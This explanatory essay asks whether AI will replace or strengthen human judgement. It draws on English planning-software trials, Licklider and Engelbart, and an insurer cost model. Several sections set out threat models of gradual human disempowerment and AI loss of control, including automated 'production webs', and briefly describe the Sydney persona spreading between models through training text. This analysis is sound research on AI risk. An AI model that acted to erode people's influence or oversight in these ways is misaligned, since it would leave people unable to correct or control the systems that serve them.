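# Will AI Replace Human Judgement or Strengthen It? The Displacement Argument and Its Evidence

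## What is the difference between replacing human judgement and strengthening it?

People can use artificial intelligence (AI) to help them reach a decision, or they can have it decide for them. The displacement argument holds that the second use will prevail because ordinary incentives, such as cost and speed, favour it, and that people will lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as it spreads. The argument does not depend on AI systems malfunctioning or disobeying. People have influence over an outcome to the degree that it would change if they wanted something different. For example, a town's residents have influence over its bus routes if the routes would move once enough residents wanted them elsewhere.

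Human judgement means weighing facts and values to reach a decision that the person making it can answer for. A planning officer, the local official who assesses building applications in England, does this when a family wants a larger kitchen and the extension would darken the neighbour's garden. The officer can measure how much light the neighbour would lose, but must still decide whether the kitchen is worth it, give reasons and face anyone who objects. The UK's Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) is developing software for these officers. Its *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) lists what the ministry regards as the officer's own part: balancing competing considerations, knowing the local context, and weighing the effect on people's homes and communities.

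Collective reasoning covers the ways groups pool knowledge, argue, correct errors and make decisions, including public deliberation, science, courts and elections. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) notes that deliberative democrats think a legitimate collective decision rests on reasoned exchange. This demands more than a decision that matches what people already wanted. Critics answer that real deliberation favours speakers who already have power, status and information. A study of 115 California cities, cited by Sanchez (2026) in *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*, supports the critics. It found that people who spoke at public hearings were older, whiter, and more likely to be male and own homes than the average member of their community. The process AI might replace is therefore often flawed.

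An AI substitute produces the decision or opinion itself, so nobody needs the person for it. Augmentation is use of AI that improves people's reasoning while they still do the reasoning. For groups, this can mean making disagreements, trade-offs and the paths to a decision easier to see. De Liddo and co-authors set this aim for AI in a chapter that *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises. Displacement is the loss of people's part in forming judgements.

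### A council chooses where to build

Suppose a city council has to adopt a housing plan that fixes where new homes will go.

In one version, residents send in several thousand comments. Software sorts them, summarises the evidence on traffic, schools and flooding, and shows where residents disagree. Perhaps nearly everyone accepts that homes are needed, and the disagreement is about a single field. Residents read the summaries and reply to one another, and some change their minds. Planning officers check the summaries against the original comments and draft options. The councillors weigh the loss of the field against the need for homes, vote, and defend their decision at the next election.

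In the other version, the council skips the consultation. Software uses existing data to predict what each group of residents would say, scores every site against those predictions and the council's policies, and recommends a plan with written reasons. An officer checks it for obvious mistakes. The councillors still vote, and the decision is still legally theirs. But residents have contributed only data about themselves, and unless a councillor reopens the question, no person has weighed the field against the homes.

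English councils already use AI to summarise responses to consultations on local plans. Greater Cambridge Shared Planning, a local planning authority, developed the tool, PlanAI, with the University of Liverpool. It makes no recommendations and does not weigh respondents' views. According to MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), the initial trial cut the analysis from about 18.5 hours to about 16 minutes, though some councils that later tried it spent two to three weeks redacting responses, formatting data and repeating runs. About 5% of respondents to Greater Cambridge's most recent consultation opted out of the AI analysis, and staff analysed their comments by hand.

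Summarising still takes some judgement. Planners who work unaided must read every submission, some over 100 pages long, and write a report that represents them all fairly. The University of Liverpool's *The government wants local authorities to embrace AI* (2025) points out that whatever they read last is likely to sway them more. Software may remove that bias but introduce other errors. MHCLG found that some of PlanAI's reports at first did not distinguish issues raised by many people from those raised by few, and in Greenwich the tool matched some comments to the wrong policies. A councillor who reads only the summary accepts such errors without knowing it. Whether PlanAI strengthens judgement therefore depends on the officers' checking as well as on the tool.

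Parts of the other version also exist, in separate places. MHCLG has commissioned a tool that recommends decisions on small building jobs such as loft conversions. Maltby and Leow (2026) describe it in *How we’re building AI to help fix the English planning system*, writing from inside Faculty, which is building it with Google DeepMind and Google Cloud. The software summarises neighbours' comments, checks the application against local and national policy, and then recommends that the officer accept it, accept it with conditions or decline it. The officer can amend or overrule the recommendation.

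*Generative AI in Participatory Urban Planning* describes a trial in Turku, Finland, in which language models played the roles of residents and experts. The trial was meant only to evaluate a planning platform, but a council could use the same technique instead of consulting residents. It might even think this fairer, since the people who come to hearings are unrepresentative and, as Sanchez observes, AI has made written comments easier to produce and much harder to trust.

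### Why the same software can serve either version

The same kind of AI tool can support human judgement or replace it. *'Mammoth task' becomes manageable* reports that East Devon District Council used Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, to summarise 1.1 million words of comment on its draft local plan. With a different instruction, such an assistant could use the same comments to recommend a plan. "Digital twins", computer models of a place or its people, can also be used either way. Turku's researchers put synthetic residents inside one. GovInsider's *Civic digital twin?* reports that Bologna is building one to turn discussions among actual residents into structured data, so that officials can see where citizens agree or disagree. For group discussion, *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AI systems that mediate among people who still read, write and come back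 to the argument from those that simulate people with no human involved.

Faculty's planning tool both summarises the case and proposes the outcome. Whether it strengthens or replaces the officer's judgement depends on whether the officer forms a view of the case or only looks for a reason to reject the recommendation. Official accounts of the project are consistent with either. MHCLG promises that the officer will still do the weighing, and the UK government's press release *AI tool to slash planning decision times* adds that a qualified officer will review and approve every assessment. But Dezeen's *UK government hires Google to develop AI planning tool* lists "evaluating planning balance, and decision reasoning" among the processes the software is to automate, and planning balance is the profession's term for that weighing. The ministry's long-term goal is near-instant processing of routine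 decisions. An officer who approves a case moments after receiving it cannot have done much weighing, though a simple case, such as a new window, may not need much.

The tool is now called PlanAssist. *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) reports a reduction in assessment time of up to 58%, and *UK rolls out Google DeepMind's PlanAssist AI for housing decisions* (GadgetBond, 2026) reports an expansion to 12 more councils. The time saved could come from faster searching or from less thinking, so it does not show whether officers are using the tool to strengthen their judgement or to replace it.

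Under the council's predicted consultation, residents lose their part in forming the judgement even if the plan suits them perfectly. Anyone making the displacement argument has to show that this also costs them influence. Residents could still have influence if the predictions are accurate, because if they wanted something else, the predictions would change and the plan with them. That depends on how well the software tracks their wishes and on whether anyone can make the council correct it when it does not. But even accurate predictions of present opinions leave out the opinions people would have formed by arguing. A resident who wants to keep the field might give way after hearing from a neighbour who cannot find a home, and in a predicted consultation the two never have that conversation.

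### Licklider and Engelbart

The distinction goes back to the early years of computing. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work in between. In 1957 he had tried to keep track of his own working hours, and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time was spent getting into a position to think. To compare the results of six experiments, he spent several hours calculating, because no two experimenters had used the same measure, and then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. Licklider studied only himself and admitted that the sample might not be typical. He also noticed that he had chosen problems more by whether the clerical work was feasible than by whether he was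 intellectually capable of solving them. A machine that took over the clerical work could therefore widen the range of questions to which a person applied judgement.

Licklider also described the reverse arrangement. In some large automated systems of his day, the remaining operators mainly handled tasks that engineers had found infeasible to automate, and were "there more to help than to be helped". He suggested calling such systems "humanly extended machines". A planning officer who deals only with the files that the software cannot finish would be working in such a system.

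Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to be permanent. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of the functions then considered exclusively human, and he allowed that the partnership might stay useful for 10 years or 500. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He based his division of labour on what computers could not yet do, and he offered no principle about what people ought to keep for themselves.

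In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, "to gain comprehension to suit his particular needs", and to derive solutions. A system that gives a correct answer without improving the user's understanding would meet only part of that definition. In Engelbart's example, an architect's computer "clerk" calculates that one window of a planned building will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

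Engelbart did not think the person had to lead at every step. In a fictional demonstration in his report, a user named Joe starts a procedure in which the computer is "in the executive seat" and asks him questions until it has worked out a definition of a concept he has in mind. Joe chose the procedure, and he can take the resulting definition apart and change it. He also works with several colleagues on one shared structure of arguments. Anyone who disagrees attaches an objection at the point of disagreement, tagged as a dispute the group must resolve. Joe estimates that three people working this way are perhaps ten times as effective as three without the computer, though this figure is part of the story and was not measured. He expects the effect on groups to exceed the effect on individuals. The council that shows residents where they disagree applies much the same idea to a city.

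Computers in 1962 could not have run the council's other version. In late 2026, AI systems can read thousands of comments in minutes, propose hypotheses, compare options and write a reasoned recommendation. They can also write an opinion on behalf of a particular person or group, and as agents they carry out long tasks with little supervision. An organisation can now buy much of the work that Licklider assigned to people.

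### Job loss, deskilling and takeover

Displacement is different from unemployment, though some accounts join them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, describes a gradual loss of control in which AI takes over people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. In the council example, either could happen without the other. All the officers could keep their posts but spend their days approving recommendations. The council could also dismiss the staff who used to sort comments, while residents and councillors went on judging as much as before. Most people who take part in collective reasoning do not do it for a living, so voters, jurors and residents at a hearing can lose their part in it without anyone losing a salary.

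Deskilling is the loss of an ability because a machine now exercises it. According to an essay in Social Europe, an online magazine, a ministry or court could fail to notice this because measures of output look healthy as long as briefings and rulings keep coming, even as fewer and fewer staff can tell when one is wrong. Junior posts, where people learn to judge, are likely to go first, according to the essay. Displacement, however, can happen to people whose abilities are intact. A councillor with thirty years' experience of housing loses her part in the judgement once the council starts adopting recommended plans unread, even though she could still judge them well. An officer may also lose a skill without being displaced, for example by forgetting how to search paper records while still weighing cases as carefully as ever. Each loss can lead to the other, because people who stop judging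 get out of practice and are then less able to challenge a recommendation. Experiments are needed to show how much relying on AI weakens judgement.

The best-known fears about AI concern systems that seize power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts these accounts of rapid takeover with a newer class of gradual scenarios. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave the gradual kind its name and argues that people could permanently lose influence without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to take power. In the council's story, no AI system makes such an attempt. An engineer who inspected the software for deception or disobedience might find none, because it does what the council bought it to do. The council could also cancel the contract next year if it still had people able to do the work.

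## How does the literature on human disempowerment state the argument?

Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens when a whole society, not just one council, can no longer take back the work it has handed to AI. They released their paper in January 2025 and presented it later that year at ICML, a machine-learning conference. AI researchers usually use the word "alignment" for AI systems, but Kulveit and colleagues also use it for institutions. They call a government, market or culture aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want, individually or collectively, but they do not claim that today's institutions do this fully or justly.

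Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Large societal systems such as governments and economies are fairly well aligned at present, but nothing in their nature guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems aligned in two ways: by deliberate acts such as voting, and because the systems run on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both ways become weaker, and outcomes may drift from what people want.
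4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can worsen misalignment in the rest.
6. If enough of them drift together, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

### Explicit and implicit alignment

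Explicit alignment covers what people do on purpose to steer an institution, such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or refusing to work in an industry they object to. Implicit alignment comes from the institution's need for people. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and a general who needs soldiers must give orders that soldiers will carry out. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit kind matters more, and think people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

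As historical support, they cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on citizens for taxes, labour and military service. They also mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the countries became democracies about two generations later. These cases fit the claim, but being needed does not always help people. Plantation owners in the American South depended entirely on the labour of enslaved people, yet did not run the plantations for their benefit. People seem to gain influence from being needed only when they can refuse to provide what others need.

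Kulveit and colleagues accept that institutions run by humans have committed atrocities, including genocide. They make the more limited claim that even the worst regimes needed human cooperation, which left some people with influence, and that regimes that could not meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. If AI did the work instead of people, a regime might escape both limits.

People can withhold their judgement, among other things, from a government. Officials decide how to apply a law to the case in front of them, and police officers and soldiers sometimes refuse an order they think is wrong. If a government replaces these people with AI, they can no longer refuse its orders.

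### The economy, culture and the state

In the economy, disempowerment works through wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. People can buy coffee because they earn money doing work that others want done. If AI does that work, most people lose their main source of income, and firms have less reason to make what people want. Firms may also let AI systems decide whom to hire, where to invest and which suppliers to use. Kulveit and colleagues think AI differs from earlier automation because it can increasingly work out which tasks to do, whereas a person using a calculator still has to know which sum to do.

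Their paper includes a simple model, inspired by the simulations of the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages first rise and then collapse shortly before AI can do every task. If the model is right, several years of rising wages would not count against the argument. But the model assumes that the share of tasks only people can do falls to zero within a fixed time, which critics may well dispute.

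The paper defines culture broadly, to include beliefs, practices and values as well as art, and treats it as a population of ideas that compete to spread. Until now every idea has needed people to hold it and pass it on, so an ideology that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear along with them. AI systems that write, recommend and consume culture could keep such an ideology going.

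The paper's early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers covered it, so descriptions of Sydney entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. According to the paper, the actual harm was small. The case shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI model to others through public text. But Sydney spread because people found it fascinating, so the case does not show culture evolving without people.

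Culture also makes human influence harder to define, because it shapes what people want. If a government used AI to talk citizens into liking its policies, opinion polls would show that it was doing what they wanted.

States depend on citizens for tax revenue, for the staff of the police and army, and for making and applying the law. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this dependence in all three areas. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages. Surveillance and autonomous weapons could replace officers who might disobey, and could let a government stop a protest before it starts. The legal example is the closest to displacement as section 1 defined it. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Elections would continue and the winners would still sign the bills, but they would not have weighed the choices themselves.

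### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people stay comfortable, and may even grow richer, while their share of decisions shrinks. People might live on investments, government payments or a universal basic income while AI systems directed more and more of the economy, until most of its output went into computing infrastructure for purposes no person had chosen. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural effects to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists now make more elaborate work and reach wider audiences than before, yet their cultures are marginal within the states around them.

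Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy, or markets could stop maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive. Food might become expensive even while entertainment remained cheap.

Absolute disempowerment needs a separate argument from relative disempowerment, because people who own shares in AI companies, or who receive part of the output through the state, can still buy food. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would protect people for long. They cite Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocrats, who entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example supports relative disempowerment better than absolute, because the aristocrats lost their dominance but did not go hungry.

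Kulveit and colleagues also quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who said in 2024 that he personally believed there was a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. They give no probability of their own.

### How the systems worsen one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between the economy, culture and the state can spread harm as easily as they can help correct it. A government can regulate a harmful industry, but tobacco companies also spent decades using their profits to influence government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Many governments did eventually restrict smoking, so the same links also helped correct the harm. The argument therefore works only if harm spreads faster than people can repair it. Kulveit and colleagues think it would, because companies, states and individuals each have their own reasons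 to adopt AI, and those reasons grow stronger as AI improves.

They also argue that fixing a problem in one system can shift the burden to another. Suppose AI takes over most jobs, and the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People can afford to live again, but they now depend on the government for money. Because the government no longer depends on them for revenue, the payments last only as long as it is willing to make them.

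The same thing can happen with culture. If a government gains the power to protect people from manipulative AI content, it also gains power over what they see and read. Giving citizens more direct control over the government would help limit that power, but it would also let AI-shaped culture influence the government through their votes.

Redistribution could still be worthwhile under this argument, but something other than tax revenue would have to keep the government answerable, most obviously elections.

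### The rentier-state analogy

Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as evidence that elections may not be enough. These states live largely on outside income, such as oil revenue, and so need little tax from their citizens. Under a theory they take from a 1987 book edited by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani, people who pay no tax take less part in politics, while the government can use its oil money to keep elites and the army loyal. Profits from AI would have the same effects as oil revenue.

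*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI use, applies the analogy in a stronger form. It claims that most citizens of oil-rich Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because the state has no incentive to look after them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on free healthcare, schooling and many public jobs for citizens. The Gulf monarchies therefore show that a state can be generous to people who have little say in how it is run, which is close to relative disempowerment, but not that a state stops providing for citizens once it no longer needs their taxes.

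The analogy is also weaker for countries that are already democracies. Norway remained a democracy after finding large oil fields in 1969, although it kept taxing its citizens heavily and so never became a pure rentier state. Retired people also fit the theory poorly. They do little paid work, and many receive more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians court them because they vote. But pensioners live in societies that still depend on human work, and working voters expect to retire one day. No country has tested whether votes alone would protect people if almost everyone were in the pensioners' position.

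The analogy may understate the danger, because oil states still need human soldiers, police and clerks, and a state run largely by AI might not. The two cases also differ in that oil usually belongs to the state and cannot move abroad, whereas AI profits would go first to companies, which can lobby and relocate. A government that depended on those profits might become answerable to the companies.

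The analogy with rentier states gives the displacement argument limited support, mainly because it concerns money. Ministers, judges and officials in those states are still people who weigh and decide cases, so evidence about what happens when a government stops needing taxes tells us little about what happens when it stops needing human judgement. Even for the claim about money, Kulveit and colleagues do not offer a good test, which would compare similar countries before and after they found oil.

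### Earlier versions of the argument

Several writers had described parts of this process before 2025. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted the ways humanity could lose its future and called the slow ones "whimpers". In one whimper, evolutionary competition gradually erodes humanity's potential or even its core values. Bostrom was not writing about AI in particular here, but he warned that such a process could be difficult or impossible to halt once it began, so preventing it from starting might be the only feasible remedy.

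Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023) describes a specific way competition could disempower people, in a scenario that Kulveit and colleagues quote. Companies automate their internal work to move faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals also close faster. Eventually the companies form a closed "production web" that doesn't need people as workers or customers, and so has no commercial reason to protect them.

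*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) argues that human reasoning could lose influence because machine learning favours goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help succeeded. Machine learning is very good at trial and error against a measurable target, so it widens the gap between our ability to persuade Bob and our ability to help him decide. Christiano expected human reasoning to grow steadily weaker relative to reasoning improved by trial and error, until easily measured goals determined society's course.

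The example of Bob is close to the distinction between AI that substitutes for human judgement and AI that augments it. But Christiano was describing what happens if researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what people intend. The displacement argument relies on the same mechanism without assuming this failure, so its proponents have to show that the mechanism still works when AI systems obey people.

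In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguished "decisive" risks, in which one overwhelming event ends humanity's prospects, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller social harms build up past a critical threshold. These harms, such as weakened political institutions, leave society fragile until a triggering event causes collapse. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, needs no trigger and might never involve a visible collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises both accounts and notes that both assume uninterrupted technological progress.

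The closest precursor to the argument that AI will displace human judgement is *The Threat of Algocracy*, a 2016 article by the legal scholar John Danaher. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and thereby limit how people can take part. Danaher argues that legitimate public decisions must allow people to participate in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it reduces the scope for both.

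Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse as an illustration. Software assigns each item to whatever shelf space is free, so unrelated products sit side by side, and workers can find things only by following a route the software plots. They understand that the arrangement is meant to be efficient, but they could not run the warehouse without the software. Danaher feared that public decisions would also come to depend on software, first on algorithms that people can understand and later on ones they cannot.

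Danaher argues that a rough idea of how such a system works is not enough for citizens, because people subject to coercive decisions must be able to scrutinise the factors behind them, though not in every detail. He takes little comfort from the fact that programmers design these systems, since rule by programmers would raise a similar problem.

Danaher also doubts that people should simply resist. Algorithms can find tax evaders whom overstretched agencies miss, and some may be less biased than officials. His concern differs from that of Kulveit and colleagues, because a decision could be illegitimate by his standard and still give people what they want.

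### What the epistemic-risks paper adds

Kulveit and colleagues focus on the economy, culture and the state, and say only that similar arguments could apply to research and law. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) addresses collective reasoning directly. It defines epistemic risks as threats to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs, reason well and keep its sources of information healthy. Its 30 authors include Kellin Pelrine, Brian Christian and Yoshua Bengio.

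They identify three mechanisms. AI can persuade and manipulate people, whether or not anyone intends it to. It encourages cognitive offloading, or handing over mental work that people would otherwise do themselves. It also creates feedback loops, in which people and AI systems learn from each other's output and the range of ideas available to both narrows. The authors say these loops are already making ideas more alike.

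The mechanisms affect human judgement in different ways. Someone misled by a chatbot may still weigh the facts and decide, but with bad information, whereas someone who offloads the decision no longer weighs them. Feedback loops cause a problem that no individual would notice. If everyone consults similar systems, the group may become worse at finding its mistakes even if each person is better informed, because groups correct errors partly through their members making different ones.

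This strengthens the case that the loss could be hard to repair, since people would need good collective reasoning to notice that their collective reasoning had declined. Yang and colleagues collect evidence for each mechanism separately but say only that the mechanisms "likely" amplify one another. They also think AI could improve collective reasoning more than any earlier technology, but not by default.

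### The displacement argument in five premises

The argument about judgement is narrower than the one about disempowerment in general. It can be put like this:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need human judgement.
2. AI substitutes become good enough and cheap enough to compete with that judgement.
3. Ordinary incentives favour substitutes over augmentation.
4. As substitutes spread, people lose some of their capacity to judge and some of their leverage over institutions.
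5. The loss is hard to reverse.

If all five hold, people lose influence even when AI systems obey.

Most of premise 1 comes from Kulveit and colleagues, but they write about labour and thought together, and singling out judgement is an inference from their text. The narrower premise leaves out leverage that has little to do with judgement, such as that of striking warehouse workers when nobody else will pack the boxes. But it covers voters, jurors and residents at a planning hearing, whose influence never came from paid work. The word "partly" also matters, because the more elections and courts can do without implicit alignment, the less people lose when institutions stop needing their judgement.

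Premise 2 comes from Kulveit and colleagues, who expect AI to compete with people at nearly all cognitive work, and from Christiano, who describes human reasoning falling behind.

The literature gives less direct support to premise 3. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms which keep strict human oversight will lose to firms which hand control to AI. Their comparison is between closely and lightly supervised AI, rather than between AI that replaces staff and AI that helps them make better decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that before people compete with autonomous AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. During that period, augmentation would be the winning strategy. Premise 3 therefore depends on a later stage, when the human member of the team adds less than the expense and delay of including her. That stage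 is an inference, and the most direct evidence on it is what organisations buy and how they use it.

Premise 4 joins two losses that different authors describe. The loss of leverage is Kulveit and colleagues' third claim. For the loss of capacity, Yang and colleagues point to cognitive offloading. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), which summarises work by the economist Daron Acemoglu with Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, adds that people who study a question for their own purposes also contribute to shared knowledge. Someone deciding how to invest her savings, for example, learns about markets in general as well as about her own finances. Kulveit and colleagues note that people may stop learning a skill just because they expect AI to take it over, so capacity could shrink before any substitute arrives. It is again an inference that the two losses reinforce each other,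 with less capable citizens making worse use of whatever leverage they still have.

Premise 5 comes from both Bostrom and Kulveit et al. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) supports it by arguing that humanity has no central authority that sets its goals, and can lose control through many local decisions to delegate that are often sensible individually, so there might be no single decision to undo. Danaher's discussion suggests another obstacle, which is that people would have to give up real benefits to reverse those decisions.

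*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates evidence that a mechanism exists from evidence that it leads to an irreversible end. By that standard, recovery could be difficult but still possible for a country that depended heavily on AI, if it kept people who could do the work and a legal way to put them back in charge. The displacement argument requires only that recovery would be slow and difficult, but Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion that the loss would be an existential catastrophe requires that it be permanent.

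### Telling augmentation from displacement

Premises 3 and 4 both assume that we can tell when AI substitutes for people and when it augments them. Kulveit and colleagues list this as an open research question, asking how to distinguish helpful augmentation of people's abilities from harmful displacement of their influence.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) distinguishes between language models as tools and as participants. A model is a tool while people keep the authority to decide what counts as a good reason and whether the group has reasoned well. It becomes a participant once the group treats its contributions as reasons in their own right. By this test, software that sorts residents' comments for a council would be a tool, but it would become a participant if councillors cited its recommendation as a reason to build on a field. The test works well for open discussion but less well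 for offices, where an official can have full authority over a recommendation and never use it.

*Who's in Charge?* looks instead at what happens to the person. It uses "situational disempowerment" for cases in which someone's beliefs become less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less in line with their values. Under this definition, deferring to an AI system is not disempowering in itself. For example, a patient who follows sound advice about when to take a medicine is not disempowered.

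That seems right for the patient, but the definition applies to one person at a time, and the displacement argument is about what people can do together. Suppose every resident of a town lets an AI system answer the council's consultations on housing, and every answer matches what the resident thinks. Under this definition, no resident is situationally disempowered. Yet the council no longer needs residents to think about housing, and residents no longer hear each other's reasons.

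## Why would organisations replace human judgement, and how far have they gone?

Organisations have stronger reasons than individuals to hand over judgement to AI. A resident who lets an AI system answer the council's consultation saves an evening, but an organisation pays for judgement by the hour and competes with others that may stop paying for it.

### What pushes firms towards AI

Suppose one insurer settles claims in minutes with AI, while its rival waits two days for an adjuster to read each file. The rival may lose customers even if its adjusters make slightly better decisions, because customers notice the delay but can't easily judge the decisions.

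Human attention can also become the slowest part of a firm's work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is an extreme case. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. In software, human review of code had become the constraint by June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A firm in this position can hire more reviewers, build tools that show them what matters, or let work through unread. Anthropic's staff have been building such tools and monitoring their agents. As output grows, an hour of human attention becomes more valuable, but firms also save more by doing without it.

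AI is also cheap to copy. Each new claims adjuster takes years to train, whereas an AI developer pays for training once, although each copy still costs money to run. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) represents this by dividing the training cost by the number of deployments. A system that costs £1 million a year to develop would add £100,000 to the cost of each deployment if there were 10, but only £100 if there were 10,000.

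Regulation can further encourage organisations to choose software over people. Labour law limits how long people may work and how employers may dismiss them, but few comparable rules apply to software. Some laws favour people, such as the EU's data protection regulation, which gives individuals a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. But unless regulators check that a person really decides, a firm can comply with such a rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

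Finally, firms may stop training people before AI can replace them. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, describes one that decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could now use AI to query the company's databases themselves. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, objects that juniors learn what to question in a result by writing and defending such queries. The company saves a few salaries now, but in ten years it may have few senior analysts able to check the AI, which would make relying on it seem sensible.

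### What pushes governments

Governments rarely lose customers to a competitor, but a government that believes a hostile state is using AI to plan operations or run its administration faster will be reluctant to keep slower human procedures. Rulers may also want more control over their officials, who can leak information, delay work or refuse orders.

Voters may welcome some of this control, because officials can also use their discretion corruptly, for example by awarding a contract to a cousin. When Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister in September 2025, he presented it as a way to rid public tenders of corruption. But software that limits officials' discretion in this way could also prevent them from refusing an unlawful order.

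### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that replacing people affects their power as well as their pay. The title refers to Alan Turing's proposal to test machines by whether they can pass for human in conversation. In his account, the more closely AI imitates people, the better it substitutes for them, and the more economic and political bargaining power workers lose to whoever controls the technology. If AI instead helps people do things they could not do before, the work still requires them, and they can insist on a share of the gains.

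If only one radiologist can interpret a hospital's scans, the hospital can't use its scanner without her. When she threatens to leave, it has to listen to her about pay and about how it treats patients. Once software can read the scans alone, her threat gives the hospital little reason to listen. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because people who have lost their bargaining power have no way to improve their position.

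Brynjolfsson does not think substitution is usually the more valuable use of AI. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, the Greeks would have gained leisure but not modern medicine, because most progress since then has come from doing new things. Yet he sees excessive incentives to automate among researchers, who treat matching human performance as the goal; managers, who find it easier to put a machine into an existing process than to invent a new one; and governments, which tax labour more heavily than capital. He compares two ventures that each make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both owe corporate tax, but only the first also generates payroll and income taxes from its workers.

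This gives the displacement argument's third premise some of the support it lacked, by offering a reason why organisations might choose substitutes even when augmentation would produce more. It also suggests that the premise depends partly on policy, since a legislature could tax the two ventures more equally. But Brynjolfsson was writing about workers, and his argument does not show that a government would stop needing people's votes.

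### When does it pay to keep a person?

Banerjee and colleagues published a condition in July 2026 for when an organisation that minimises its costs will give a task to AI. It does so when

cost of AI + λ × risk of AI < cost of person + λ × risk of person

Here λ (lambda) is the weight the organisation gives to risk, which converts errors and other failures into a monetary cost. The risk of AI combines unreliability, legal exposure and damage to reputation, each with its own weight. A person's risk includes mistakes, absence and resignation. An organisation can therefore keep a person who costs more than the AI if the AI is sufficiently riskier.

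In an invented example, an adjuster costs an insurer £30 per claim and gets 3 claims in 100 wrong. An AI system costs £2 per claim and gets 5 in 100 wrong. Let risk be the error rate and λ be what one error costs the insurer.

If an error costs £100, perhaps for an apology and a small refund, the adjuster's total is £30 + £3 = £33 per claim and the AI's is £2 + £5 = £7, so the insurer replaces the adjuster. If courts make the insurer pay £5,000 for each error, the adjuster's total is £30 + £150 = £180 and the AI's is £2 + £250 = £252, so the adjuster stays. The totals are equal when an error costs £1,400.

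Banerjee and colleagues compare people with AI but do not model the two working together to make a better decision. The same arithmetic can include that option. For example, an adjuster might spend £10 worth of time checking each AI decision and reduce the error rate to 2 in 100.

| | Direct cost per claim | Errors per 100 claims | Total if an error costs £100 | Total if an error costs £5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
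| Adjuster alone | £30 | 3 | £33 | £180 |
| AI alone | £2 | 5 | £7 | £252 |
| AI with an effective check | £12 | 2 | £14 | £112 |
| AI with a check that catches nothing | £12 | 5 | £17 | £262 |

Augmentation is the cheapest choice when liability is high, provided the check catches errors. If liability is low, even an excellent check isn't worth £10. An insurer that pays for checking but gets only a signature pays for both the check and the AI's errors, although the signature may still satisfy a regulator. Experiments are needed to show whether people checking AI improve its decisions.

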